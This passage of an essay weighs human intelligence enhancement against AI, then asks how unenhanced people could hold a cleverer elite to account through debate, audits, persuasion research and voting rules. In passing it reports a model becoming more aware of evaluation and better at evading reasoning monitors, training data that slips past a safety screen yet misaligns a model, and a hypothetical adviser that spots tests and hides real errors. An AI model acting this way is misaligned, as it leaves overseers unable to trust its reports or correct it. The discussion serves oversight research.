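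Benson-Tilsen, who shares MIRI's hopes for enhancement, thinks that giving it only to good people is largely infeasible and morally fraught. *HIA and X-risk part 1* (HIA is human intelligence amplification) also favours wide access because, if only a few people can use a powerful technology, a minority with bad aims may capture it, or the people who have it may start to abandon ordinary morality. With wide access, a public programme could still choose its team from a large enhanced population, but there would also be enhanced people outside the programme.

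### Why AI might be easier to align

The AI researcher Beren Millidge took the opposite view in November 2025, arguing that enhancing humans poses a "deeper and more intractable alignment problem than AI alignment". *Positives of a future with human capability improvement over an AI future* quotes this claim to dispute it.

People have innate drives for survival, pleasure, status and power, which often conflict with the common good. Some clever people have no conscience and can plan a betrayal for years. Wealth and power also tend to corrupt people whose values were decent. Developers have to find out whether a new AI system has such traits, but we can be sure that some people in a large group do.

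Developers can inspect an AI system more closely than anyone can inspect a person. They can read the reasoning that many systems write out before answering, and can examine signals inside the network without the system detecting it. Brain scanners can pick up some words and images but nothing as complex as a secret plan, and people know when they are being scanned.

This advantage looks smaller in late 2026. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), reports that the model showed more signs of knowing when it was being evaluated and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Developers can still see far more of an AI system's thinking than an employer can see of an employee's, but what they see is less reliable than before.

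Developers can also pause a system, run several copies through different tests, or restore an earlier version, which nobody can do with a researcher who changes after a promotion. This difference has not shrunk, but restoring an earlier version helps only if somebody notices that the current one has gone wrong, so it also depends on monitoring.

A developer who has aligned one AI system can copy it and use it everywhere, whereas every enhanced person is different and might go wrong in a different way. But copies share their faults. If a system used in 300 copies has a 1 per cent chance of a hidden flaw, there is a 1 per cent chance that all 300 have it. If each of 300 people independently has a 1 per cent chance of being treacherous, there is a 95 per cent chance that at least one is, but almost no chance that most are.

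The best recent evidence for Millidge's side comes from retraining. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents work on ten failures in small models, including deception and flattery, and the agents reduced all ten. No one can retrain a dishonest adult in a similar way. However, researchers already knew how to measure these failures. Balcells Obeso and colleagues also showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026) that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a small model misaligned, so developers don't fully control what a system learns. Schools have even less control, since pupils often conclude the opposite of what they are taught.

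Geneticists could try to make enhanced people kinder as well as cleverer. But personality seems to depend more on combinations of genes than intelligence does, and combinations are harder to identify than single genes. Each experiment would also take about twenty years.

Millidge is right that people have better tools for controlling AI systems than for controlling each other, but it doesn't follow that AI systems are safer. A farmer has fences and ropes to control a bull and no such tools for a neighbour, but would still rather leave the children with the neighbour. We also have good reason not to want such tools for people. If a tenth of an enhanced generation turned out to be plotting against everyone else, no decent society could delete them or rewrite their minds. It would have to rely on laws, courts and the power to remove people from office.

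### What similar minds would guarantee

*Positives of a future* argues that similar beings tend to have similar values. If values change fairly smoothly as a mind changes, a somewhat enhanced human should still have fairly good ones. The paper compares human values to an arrow that landed somewhere before we drew the target around it. Shooting a similar arrow in a similar way is a decent strategy for hitting that target again, but an AI is a very different arrow.

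This is a good reason to expect that a child with an IQ of 175 would grow up to love her friends and dislike cruelty. But how people behave also depends on their position. An official may start taking bribes in his third term even though his brain architecture is the same as it was in his first. The commissioned team would be in a position that no human has ever occupied.

The same post points out that enhanced people would grow up in different families, schools and countries, so no single company would control them. They would need the same air, food and temperature as everyone else, which makes them less likely than AI systems to ruin the environment for other people. Laws that stopped swindlers from cheating an enhanced child's parents would also protect the Amish. These points apply well to the voluntary class, at least in its early generations, but less well to the commissioned team,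 whose 300 members would share an employer and a task.

In the discussion below the post, a commenter says it would be fine if 1 per cent of enhanced people were psychopaths, because the others could deal with them. The psychopaths would also have reason to cooperate, since a misaligned superintelligence would kill them too. This seems right during alignment research, but a selfish member would have much less reason to cooperate once there was an AI that obeyed the team. The same commenter would happily leave the future to about ten enhanced clones of the commenter. That shows confidence in human values, but other people would presumably want the clones to be of themselves instead.

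The post also imagines that enhanced people build a sealed state and kill everyone outside it, through pollution or by clearing land for factories. It calls this a very bad thing to do, but says that the result "would still be a human future" and that this is pretty important. Someone who wants humanity's projects to continue may find some comfort in that. Humans would still be in control by the weak standard, but the people outside would not benefit from their killers being human.

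### Cleverer but no wiser

In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, an exercise in self-doubt, Benson-Tilsen also collects reasons to think that enhancement would make AI more dangerous. Benson-Tilsen disagrees with many of them but says that some give real pause.

Several worries about enhancement concern where the extra talent would go. Clever people often like technical puzzles they can work on alone, which draws them to AI research, and AI companies pay well. Greater intelligence might also speed up work on AI's capabilities more than work on its safety. Capabilities researchers can try many ideas at once and quickly see which ones work, while alignment researchers have to understand a long series of obstacles before they know where to look. Regulation might speed up least, because persuading officials depends more on patience and legwork than on intelligence.

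Enhanced people may also differ from others in character. People who use a controversial technology may be more willing than most to ignore warnings, and their children may learn this from them. Enhanced people may turn against society if others persecute them, or become overconfident from always being the cleverest people in the room. A large early cohort could form a close community whose members make the same mistakes and seldom correct each other, and the public might trust them too much to object.

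Finally, enhancement might raise capability without raising wisdom. A three-year-old who gained an adult's strength and self-control would do little damage, but one who gained only the strength would be dangerous. Laboratories would probably raise IQ because they can measure it, and nobody has a comparable test for wisdom. One commenter calls this the strongest argument against enhancement. Another estimates that about 11 million people have IQs above 145 and observes that almost none of them work on the dangers of AI. That might show that intelligence does little for strategic judgment, although some of the 11 million may have considered the dangers and found them unconvincing.

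*HIA and X-risk part 1* replies that good judgment is a difficult mental task, so more brainpower should help with it. It also argues that good outcomes need more ideas than bad ones, as performing surgery takes far more knowledge than cutting a patient open. Persson and Savulescu (2011), in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, agree that harming is easier than benefiting, but conclude that cognitive enhancement is dangerous unless people also become more moral.

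An example shows how both could be right. Suppose that designing a deadly virus takes an IQ of 145 and designing a defence takes 160. In an ordinary population of a million, about 1,350 people could design the virus and 32 could design the defence. If everyone gained 15 points, those numbers would rise to about 22,750 and 1,350. Possible defenders would increase 43-fold and possible attackers only 17-fold, which supports Benson-Tilsen. But 21,400 more people could design the virus, and one attacker may be enough to cause a disaster. The case for enhancement is stronger when ordinary people can already cause the disaster, as Benson-Tilsen believes they can with AI.

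Persson and Savulescu therefore favour moral enhancement, but parents might not choose it. *Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation* describes a survey about biomedically enhancing nineteen traits, in which people were least willing to enhance empathy and kindness. An ambitious parent might worry that a very kind child would lose out to ruthless ones.

### Cooperation between equals

Experiments give some support to the hope that cleverer people cooperate better. Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2016), in *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, recruited 792 university students to play a series of games. In the main treatment, students took a reasoning test and returned two days later to play in groups with similar scores, without knowing how the researchers had formed the groups.

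They played a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, each of two players chose whether to cooperate or defect. Each got 48 points if both cooperated and 25 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 50 and the other got 12. After each round there was a 75 per cent chance that the same pair would play another, so a match lasted four rounds on average.

Both groups started by cooperating at similar rates. Over the session, cooperation rose to between 80 and 90 per cent in the high-scoring group and stayed at about 40 per cent in the low-scoring group. In mixed groups, cooperation rose among both high and low scorers, and their earnings converged, so the high scorers don't seem to have exploited the others.

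High and low scorers gave similar answers when Proto and colleagues asked whether they cooperated because it was right or because it felt nice. They differed mainly in how consistently they followed a good strategy. Low scorers more often defected just after both players had cooperated, which gained them 2 points but lost the other player's trust. When the chance of another round was only 50 per cent, high scorers also mostly failed to establish high rates of cooperation.

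We can learn little from this about people without leverage. Against a partner who cooperates until crossed and then always defects, a player can expect 192 points over a match by always cooperating and 125 by always defecting. If the partner has to cooperate whatever happens, always cooperating is still worth 192 points, but always defecting is worth 200. A clever and selfish player would therefore cooperate with the first partner and exploit the second.

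Knowing that a partner is less able can also reduce trust. Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues (2023), in *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, had 100 people play the same game and showed some of them roughly how their partner had scored on a reasoning test. Among players who had outscored their partner, this information cut the odds of cooperating in the first round by almost 80 per cent, so their partners earned about 2.3 points less in that round.

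In another game, Lambrecht and colleagues had 170 people try to coordinate on one of two outcomes, each favouring a different player. The favoured player got 48 points and the other got 25. Players who knew they were the more able one pushed harder for the outcome that favoured them. When the researchers cut the smaller share to 12 points in a game with 160 other people, the more able players stopped doing this. Lambrecht and colleagues suggest that they were discouraged from pushing because the less able players had become less willing to give in.

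Simpler games show how people behave when resistance is impossible. In the ultimatum game, one person proposes how to split some money and the other can refuse, in which case neither gets anything. A 2004 review found that proposers offered about 40 per cent on average. In the dictator game, the other person can't refuse. Christoph Engel's 2011 review found that people gave away about 28 per cent on average and more than a third gave nothing. Most people are therefore somewhat generous even to those who have no leverage, but someone who depends on a single powerful person can't count on that person being as generous as the average.

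### What power does to people

Some of the best-known experiments suggesting that power corrupts have not held up. In 2006 Adam Galinsky and colleagues reported that recalling a time when they had power over someone made students worse at taking other people's point of view. Many Labs 3, a 2016 project that repeated one of their experiments with roughly 3,000 people, found no such effect. In 2012 Paul Piff and colleagues reported that drivers of expensive cars in California were more likely to cut in front of other drivers and pedestrians. Another team repeated both road studies in 2023 and did not find the pattern.

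Recalling a powerful moment for a few minutes is a poor substitute for having power, and an expensive car is a worse one. Samuel Bendahan and colleagues tested power more directly in *Leader Corruption Depends on Power and Testosterone* (2015) by giving leaders real control over other people's pay. Leaders could take more for themselves by choosing an option that left the whole group with less. In a first experiment with 478 people, leaders did this more often when they had more followers or a wider range of choices.

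The second experiment, with 240 people, is directly relevant to MIRI's first condition. Bendahan and colleagues measured the leaders' honesty in advance. Honest leaders behaved better at first, but their honesty did not protect them from being corrupted by power over time. This is a single study with small sums of money, and it needs independent replication. If the result holds for larger prizes, a team chosen for visible altruism would probably behave well in its first year, though we could be much less sure of its behavior in its twentieth.

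### Citizens and guardians

Jefferson, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Enhancement and Civic Virtue* that some biomedical enhancements could make people better citizens by promoting tolerance, solidarity and a willingness to reason with people they disagree with. They compare enhancement to education, which benefits society partly because educated people take a more informed part in politics. But they are discussing a wide range of enhancements, and they accept that worries about solidarity are justified if the enhancement is only cognitive. They also consider the possibility that an elite expert at politics would use its skill to serve itself.

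An enhanced elite that sincerely wanted to help could still fail the people it served. *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, by the computer scientist Conitzer, illustrates this problem through fictional memoirs by humans whose purpose is to serve ants. The story is about superintelligent AI and sets human enhancement aside, but it can also apply to a well-meaning enhanced elite.

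In the first memoir, the humans build bridges for the ants and spear anteaters, as the ants would wish. When a disease breaks out, they don't know what to do, because they have never studied anything that ants don't care about. In later versions, the humans are allowed to study. In some, they are only allowed to give advice, but they can't explain infection to an ant. In others, they are only allowed to act in ways that ants can recognise, so they lead infected ants away from the colony but can't use a fungicide, and many colonies collapse.

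Giving the humans more freedom causes different problems. In one memoir, the humans get their satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they farm anteaters, release them beside the colonies and then kill them. In another, they treat the anthill as sacred and fill the galaxy with laboratories to protect it, but never let the ants leave Earth. In the last, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences debates what ants would want if they understood physics. It decides that some ants would like to travel close to the speed of light, so the humans build them a spaceship.

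The humans on the council are doing their best, but Conitzer doubts that their question has an answer, because an ant that understood physics would no longer be much like an ant. If the council instead decided to maximise the ants' pleasure, it would be acting on its own idea of what is good for them.

The difference between enhanced and unenhanced people would be far smaller. Someone with an IQ of 175 would have learned to speak from ordinary parents, and could explain a great deal to anyone willing to spend an afternoon on it. Conitzer allows that if the gap were modest, the less intelligent side could still contribute usefully to decisions, with a lot of effort and help. A kind team could therefore usually ask people what they wanted instead of guessing. But asking takes time, and the team might come to trust its own predictions of the answers. It would then resemble the council, even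 though the people it served could say what they wanted.

### How far motives could replace accountability

People who want human control mainly for protection have good reason to value shared motives. Most people would find it unthinkable to kill billions of others, and there is no obvious reason modest enhancement would change that. Nobody can yet be nearly as confident that a superintelligence would share this aversion. This is a reason to prefer the commissioned team to an AI that no one understands, if those are the only choices.

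More reliable motives can replace accountability for longer, but not indefinitely. If good character halved a 1 per cent annual risk of disaster, the total risk would be about 5 per cent over ten years but still about 22 per cent over fifty. Keeping the total below 5 per cent over fifty years would require an annual risk of about 0.1 per cent. No existing test of character comes close to showing that the risk is that low, and the risk also includes honest errors, which good motives do little to prevent.

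The case for relying on motives is therefore strongest for a team with a short, definite task. It is weaker for the voluntary class, whose members would hold power for generations and care most about their own descendants. The implant owners' kindness may not help at all if their implants determine which options they see.

Yudkowsky and Soares's third condition is a well-designed institution, so they do not rely on motives alone. The institution's staff, some or all of whom might be unenhanced, would need to notice when the team was mistaken or had begun to act in its own interest.

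## Can people who understand less hold those who understand more to account?

A driver whose car makes a strange noise often can't tell whether it needs the new gearbox her mechanic recommends. When she collects the car, she may not know whether he fitted one. Economists call this a principal-agent problem. One person, the agent, acts for another, the principal, and knows more about the job or about how honestly he did it. If the mechanic can gain by misleading the driver, she needs some way to keep him honest without becoming a mechanic herself.

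The public would have the same problem with enhanced people who controlled AI. To meet the fourth requirement of the human-control test, contestability, the public therefore needs to know when to challenge them, as well as have the legal right to do so.

### How people manage today

Patients rarely know whether a surgeon has chosen the right operation, but they can see whether they recover, ask another surgeon, and sue if something goes badly wrong. Shareholders can't follow most of what managers do, so they tie managers' pay to the share price, hire auditors to check the accounts, and sell their shares if they lose confidence. Voters mostly judge governments by whether life has got better, and rely on opposition politicians and journalists to find out what ministers would rather hide.

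Judging by results needs the least understanding, so it should work even when the comprehension gap is very large. A town can tell that its lights have gone out, however clever the people running the power station are. But this works only when results come soon and often, so it doesn't work for rare disasters. Suppose a team has switched on 100 AI systems without a disaster. The risk from each system could still be 3 per cent, because at that rate about one team in twenty would get through 100 systems safely by luck. To be equally confident that the risk was below 0.1 per cent, the public would need a record of about 3,000 safe systems.

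Random checks also work when the checker understands less, if each item is simple enough. An auditor doesn't have to be as good at business as the managers she audits, because she can pick some invoices at random and find out whether the goods exist. If 50 of a team's 1,000 reports contain a false statement that an outsider could detect, an auditor who checks 50 reports at random has about a 93 per cent chance of catching at least one. If only one report contains such a statement, her chance falls to 5 per cent. She will therefore probably miss a team that lies only once, even if it does so when it matters most.

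The other methods are more fragile. If the gap in understanding is wide, only another enhanced person could give a useful second opinion, and that person might be a colleague of the one being checked. Pay tied to results encourages agents to raise whatever figure the principal measures, and cleverer agents will find more ways to raise it without doing the job. Shareholders can sell their shares, but people can't leave if the whole world depends on the same AI systems.

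### When checking is easier than finding

Sometimes people can check an answer they could never have found. In July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra, and credited an AI system, Claude Fable, with work that led to it. The conjecture is about rules that turn one list of numbers into another by adding, subtracting and multiplying. A standard test shows whether such a rule is reversible near every point, so that different inputs very close together never give the same output. According to the conjecture, any rule that passes the test is reversible everywhere, so no two different inputs give the same output.

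The counterexample is a rule that takes three numbers, x, y and z, and gives three back. The last of the three is:

2x − 3x²y − x³z

For the input (1, −3/2, 13/2), this comes to 2 + 4.5 − 6.5 = 0. For (−1, 3/2, 13/2), it comes to −2 − 4.5 + 6.5 = 0. The other two outputs also match, so two different inputs give the same three outputs and the rule isn't reversible. Confirming that the rule passes the test takes longer but is routine algebra.

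The mathematician Terence Tao calls this "an extremely quick verification" in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz date their computer check to the same day as the announcement in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026). Finding the rule was much harder. To pass the test, it had to satisfy 1,329 equations at once, but a typical polynomial of that degree has only 120 adjustable numbers, so brute force looked highly unlikely to succeed. Tao still has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation of why one step works. People can therefore be certain that an answer is right without fully understanding it.

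The commissioned team could earn parliament's trust by giving it a proof, in a form that a computer can check, that a new system can't send a message out of the building without a signed approval. Members wouldn't need to follow the proof, but they would need to trust the checking program, which ordinary programmers can inspect. They would also need to decide whether the team has proved the right thing, since the system might still be able to persuade a guard to sign.

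A claim that an AI system is dangerous is usually easier to check than a claim that it is safe. One counterexample refuted the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions, but the two-dimensional case remains open, and the lack of a known counterexample doesn't prove it true. In the same way, a researcher who finds a question that makes an AI system lie can show the answer to anyone, while a team that says no such question exists may have no way to prove it. One honest dissenter could therefore help the public a great deal, provided that outsiders can run the system and check the claim.

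Choices about goals have no such check, because the right choice depends partly on what people want. If the team could slow ageing so that people lived to 200, but only if the world had far fewer children, a voter wouldn't need an enhanced mind to have a view. But she would need to know what each option would lead to, and the people telling her might favour one of them.

### Rival experts and a lay judge

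When ordinary people can't check a claim themselves, they can listen to two experts who disagree, as courts have long done. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed a version for AI safety, called debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. Debate works only if lies are harder to defend than the truth when a capable opponent is trying to expose them.

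Researchers usually compare debate between two experts with a single expert who argues for one answer and is wrong half the time. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) reports an experiment in which judges answered questions about a text that only the experts could read. The judges were right 74 per cent of the time after hearing one human expert and 84 per cent after hearing two who disagreed. When the experts were the weaker AI systems of the time, adding a second made no clear difference.

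Later experiments tested judges on topics they already had opinions about. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that debate improved judges' accuracy on disputed claims about COVID-19 by 6.9 per cent, while a single adviser slightly reduced it. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues asked 507 people about little-known science, such as the history of supersonic aircraft, and made sure that about half began with a false belief. Reading a debate between two copies of an AI model raised accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, while a single AI expert did not improve it.

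That is a real gain, but the judges began below the 50 per cent they would have got by guessing. With roughly 100 people in each part of the experiment, 57.6 per cent isn't clearly better than guessing. Small groups did best. When Carro and colleagues combined the judges' votes, giving some more weight than others, accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. Letting judges discuss the debate with each other added nothing. A method that is wrong about a third of the time is too unreliable for deciding whether to switch on a superintelligence, though it might be good enough for choosing which of a team's claims to investigate.

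A second expert who criticises the first doesn't always help a less knowledgeable judge. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, had weaker AI systems judge stronger ones on programming and logic puzzles. Adding a critic helped in three of five pairings, mainly because judges stopped accepting wrong answers. There, the critic was better than the judge at spotting errors, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge summarised its objections instead of checking them. If lay people behave similarly, a critic should give them something they can check, such as an input that makes a program fail.

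Rhetoric can also defeat the method. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), by Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, reports an experiment in which 369 people read debates between AI systems about who had committed the crime in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used a trick such as needless jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy. The tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right. Only 30 per cent of readers identified the side using the trick. Speaking order had an even larger effect. Readers were right 63 per cent of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41 per cent when it spoke second.

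Liu and colleagues kept only debates in which the trick had already swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary debates might be less vulnerable. Among the judges who explained their verdicts, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for the rest. That doesn't prove that telling people to look at physical evidence would help, but it would be easy to try.

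Debate among enhanced people also requires the debaters to be real rivals. If two members of the commissioned team argue in front of parliament, both may avoid a subject that would embarrass the team. A debater could also hide a flaw in an argument so long that an honest opponent knows something is wrong but can't find the flaw quickly enough to show it to a lay judge.

### AI advisers for everyone else

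Unenhanced people could also use AI systems of their own. An AI adviser working for parliament could read everything the commissioned team published, flag any report that contradicted the previous year's, and explain a hard argument as often as members asked.

AI systems already judge some disputes better than people do. In the COVID-19 study, AI judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5 per cent of the time after a debate, compared with 70.1 per cent for human judges. But debate may not help every AI judge. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, it raised one AI judge's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, while another's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, possibly by chance. If members of parliament simply accept their adviser's verdict, the adviser, rather than the members, is holding the team to account.

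It then matters a great deal who built the adviser. If enhanced people run the world's most capable AI systems, they may well have trained this one too. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues warn in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) that companies could tilt political contests by deciding which positions their models will argue for, even if both sides have equal access to them.

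Asking several advisers helps only if they make different mistakes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports how closely errors matched on panels made up of copies of one AI judge. On a scale where 0 means independent errors and 1 means identical ones, the results were 0.94 to 0.97 for one family of models and 0.66 to 0.71 for another. A standard formula gives the number of independent advisers that a panel is worth:

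effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of advisers and ρ is the correlation between their errors. At a correlation of 0.7, five advisers are equivalent to about 1.3 independent ones, and twenty to only 1.4. Mixing models from different families didn't make their errors independent. Those panels had a narrow task, but advisers trained on much the same material would probably share mistakes about larger questions too.

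Parliament could test an AI adviser by planting errors in old reports and counting how many it found. But a disloyal adviser that could recognise a test would report all the planted errors, then stay silent about a real one that mattered. An older model, built before enhanced people ran AI, would be easier to trust, but it would add little if it were no better than Parliament at finding errors. The best adviser would be a capable one whose makers didn't depend on the enhanced group, but fewer people outside the group would be able to build it as the gap in understanding widened.

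### Does consent survive better persuasion?

Enhanced people might not need to deceive or overrule anyone if they could persuade everyone else to agree with them. Hackenburg and colleagues have shown that AI already gives a large advantage in persuasion. In one experiment, 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, tried to change British people's views on policy in text conversations. The debaters could choose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and AI moved it by 4.6 points more. In another experiment, AI increased donations to Save the Children by about 21p of a £1 bonus, while professional fundraisers increased them by about 7p.

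The AI systems' advantage seems to come from volume. They wrote 294 words per message with almost no delay, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. This is mildly reassuring about enhanced people, who would still have to talk and type at roughly human speed, though the AI systems they ran would not.

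Listeners were bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether listeners felt that the persuader had lied or made things up. But in a follow-up five to ten months later, AI's persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

In these conversations, somebody set out to persuade people whom the researchers had paid to take part. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to everyday life by giving 3,160 American voters a chatbot to use for ordinary tasks. For some of them, the chatbot secretly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. After eight weeks,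 this had moved support for a specific proposal by about 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from zero, whereas a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21 points.

The hidden campaign was weak partly because the chatbot had few chances to mention the subject. It did so in only 3.4 per cent of conversations, and four in ten people never saw a mention. Seeing more mentions didn't seem to make people more likely to be persuaded, perhaps because a passing remark is much less persuasive than a sustained argument. Users also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it. Velez and colleagues point out that outsiders could detect such a campaign by regularly asking a chatbot the same questions and checking whether its answers change. However, they told their chatbot to be restrained and studied only one issue. A group that controlled most of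 the systems people used could run such campaigns for years, on many issues at once.

An open campaign is the more immediate worry, because a group that wants public approval doesn't need to hide that. Suppose 60 per cent of voters oppose giving the commissioned team permanent control of AI. Among people who opposed a policy at first, 48 per cent supported it after talking to Hackenburg and colleagues' AI. If every opponent talked to such an AI and the same share switched, and nobody campaigned on the other side, support would rise from 40 to about 69 per cent. Most of the increase might disappear within a year, but by then the team would have permanent control.

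It can be right to rely on consent given to someone who knows more. A patient's consent to an operation counts if the surgeon tells the truth and the patient is free to refuse. Consent means much less if the persuader could have obtained the opposite answer just as easily. Velez and colleagues found something close to this when their openly persuasive chatbot moved supporters of basic income against it and opponents towards it. If a campaign could win a referendum for either side, the result depends far more on who ran the campaign than on what voters wanted.

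A vote would be better evidence of consent if both sides had equally capable advocates and the public had to confirm its decision a year later, when most of the effect of any single conversation would have faded. Even with equally capable advocates, the side with the better tricks could have an advantage, as the detective stories showed. The confirming vote would fail as a safeguard if the campaign never stopped, and no one has yet tested what years of repeated open persuasion would do.

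### How large a gap accountability can bear

Nobody has tested whether ordinary people can supervise people far cleverer than anyone alive, so any answer is an extrapolation. The human judges in these experiments mostly lacked knowledge, not the ability to follow an argument. Someone who hasn't read a detective story can understand a quotation from it, but she may never understand the mathematics behind a superintelligence, however well two rivals explain it. The results therefore probably overstate how well people could supervise others whose ability far exceeds their own.

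A wide gap in understanding can be divided into smaller ones. A member of parliament could rely on a good engineer, who relies on a brilliant one, who relies on a modestly enhanced one, who checks the team. If each of these four steps succeeds 90 per cent of the time, and one mistake ruins the result, the member gets the right verdict about 66 per cent of the time. At 95 per cent per step, the figure is 81 per cent.

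*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) modelled chains of this kind for AI systems, using Elo ratings like those of chess players. With a gap of 400 points, which in chess would give the stronger player about ten of every eleven points, supervision succeeded 51.7 per cent of the time in a debate game and between 9 and 14 per cent in three other games. The success rates were lower still with stronger systems. Elo points can't be converted into IQ points, so we can't use these figures to work out where human supervision would fail, but they are a reason to expect that it would fail at some point, even with trusted intermediaries.

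Whether people can hold someone more intelligent to account probably depends more on the kind of decision than on the size of the gap in intelligence. They can supervise someone far cleverer who runs a power grid, because they will notice blackouts and can replace the management. They can also choose between goals even when the gap is wide, as long as they get honest information about the consequences. But when a decision cannot be reversed and its results come too late to learn from, they can rely only on what they can check in advance.

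The voluntary class would be the easiest of the three groups to supervise while its advantage was modest. If enhancement raised IQ by an average of 15 points, about a third of the people with an IQ above 145 would still be unenhanced, so there would be plenty of critics outside the class. If it raised IQ by 30 points, only 7 per cent would be unenhanced, and most unenhanced people would have to depend on dissenters within the class. The implant owners' advantage might come mainly from their AI, in which case critics with equally good systems could catch up without surgery.

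The commissioned team's decision is the hardest for the public to supervise, because switching on a superintelligence may be irreversible. The public could still demand proofs that a computer can check, pay a separate enhanced team to look for flaws, and refuse permission while any serious flaw remained. If the remaining disagreement were about something no unenhanced person could check, the public would have to choose between waiting and trusting the commissioned team.

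## What protections would unenhanced people need?

In 1689 the English Parliament made it illegal to keep an army in peacetime without its consent. Few members of Parliament could have commanded a regiment, and none could have defeated one. But Parliament voted the army's pay, and the law that let officers enforce discipline expired unless Parliament renewed it. Britain's armed forces still depend on legislation that Parliament must periodically renew. People with little expertise can therefore control experts, as long as the experts have to keep asking permission and need something that the others can withhold.

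Unenhanced people would need similar rules for decisions about AI that they couldn't check. At least seven protections might help.

| Protection | Requirement it mainly serves | Case it suits best |
|---|---|---|
| Equal votes that nobody can remove | Attribution | Voluntary class |
| A veto for unenhanced people | Contestability | Voluntary class |
| Mixed governing bodies | Attribution and contestability | Voluntary class |
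| A limited and revocable mandate | Contestability | Commissioned team |
| A ban on irreversible decisions | Contestability | Commissioned team |
| Open access to enhancement | Attribution | Voluntary class |
| Limits on enhancement itself | Effective control and contestability | Implant owners |

### Equal votes

Some constitutions already prevent a majority from taking away certain voting rights. Under the US Constitution, no state can lose its equal vote in the Senate without its consent, and Germany's Basic Law forbids any amendment that would abolish democracy. A treaty on AI could similarly give every adult one vote for the body that controls the most powerful systems, and forbid any later competence test for voters. That would help make the body's decisions those of humanity as a whole.

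Equal votes don't protect unenhanced people if the elected body doesn't make the important decisions. Suppose everyone elects a world council, but a technical agency staffed by enhanced people decides which AI systems may run. Every vote is still equal, but the council may decide only minor matters. The treaty would therefore have to list the decisions that belong to the elected body, such as who may train the most capable systems and who may shut them down.

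Equal votes are a suitable protection against the voluntary class, because unenhanced people would outnumber it by nine to one. Equal votes do little to protect them from private implant owners, whose power would not come from elections.

### What a veto is worth

A group can have many votes and still have no power. In the 1960s, the six members of the county board in Nassau County, New York, had 31, 31, 28, 21, 2 and 2 votes, and a proposal needed 58 to pass. Any two of the three members with the most votes could pass anything. The lawyer John Banzhaf pointed out in 1965 that the other three members, who had 25 votes between them, could never change a result.

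The Banzhaf index measures the power of each member or bloc to change the result of a vote. It is the number of possible vote combinations in which that member or bloc could change the result by switching sides, divided by the sum of those numbers for all members or blocs.

Suppose enhanced people hold 51 of the 100 seats on a council that controls AI, because they keep winning those seats on merit. If they vote as one bloc and the other 49 members vote as another, a vote can go four ways.

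| Enhanced bloc (51) | Other bloc (49) | Votes in favour | If 51 votes are needed | If 67 votes are needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 100 | Passes | Passes |
| Yes | No | 51 | Passes | Fails |
| No | Yes | 49 | Fails | Fails |
| No | No | 0 | Fails | Fails |

Under majority rule, the enhanced bloc could change the result in all four cases by changing its vote, and the other bloc could not change it in any. Their indices are therefore 100 per cent and zero, although they have almost the same number of seats. With a quota of 67, each bloc could change the result only in the two cases where the other votes yes, so each has an index of 50 per cent.

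This equality depends on the 49 voting together. If they vote separately, the enhanced bloc needs only 16 of them. If each of the 49 is equally likely to vote either way, the enhanced bloc could change the result 99.5 per cent of the time, and any one of the others could do so about 0.2 per cent of the time. The enhanced bloc's index rises to 91 per cent, leaving 9 per cent for the other 49 members combined. The index also leaves out persuasion and payment, and an enhanced group with powerful AI systems might find it easy to win over 16 people.

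A safer rule would require a majority of the unenhanced members as well as a majority of the council. The enhanced bloc would then need votes from 25 of the 49 unenhanced members, and on the same assumption it could change the result only half the time.

A high quota also protects whoever is already in office. If dismissing the people who run AI took 67 votes, the enhanced bloc could block its own dismissal, because the other members have only 49. The council should therefore require fewer votes to stop something than to start it. If suspending an AI system or dismissing its managers took 40 votes, the unenhanced members could do either without any enhanced votes, even if nine of their own members disagreed.

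### Who decides what to vote on

Suppose the council divides 100 units of computing power between the enhanced members' projects and everyone else's schools, hospitals and businesses. The quota is 67, but only the enhanced members can make proposals. If nothing passes, an old contract applies, under which everyone else gets 10 units.

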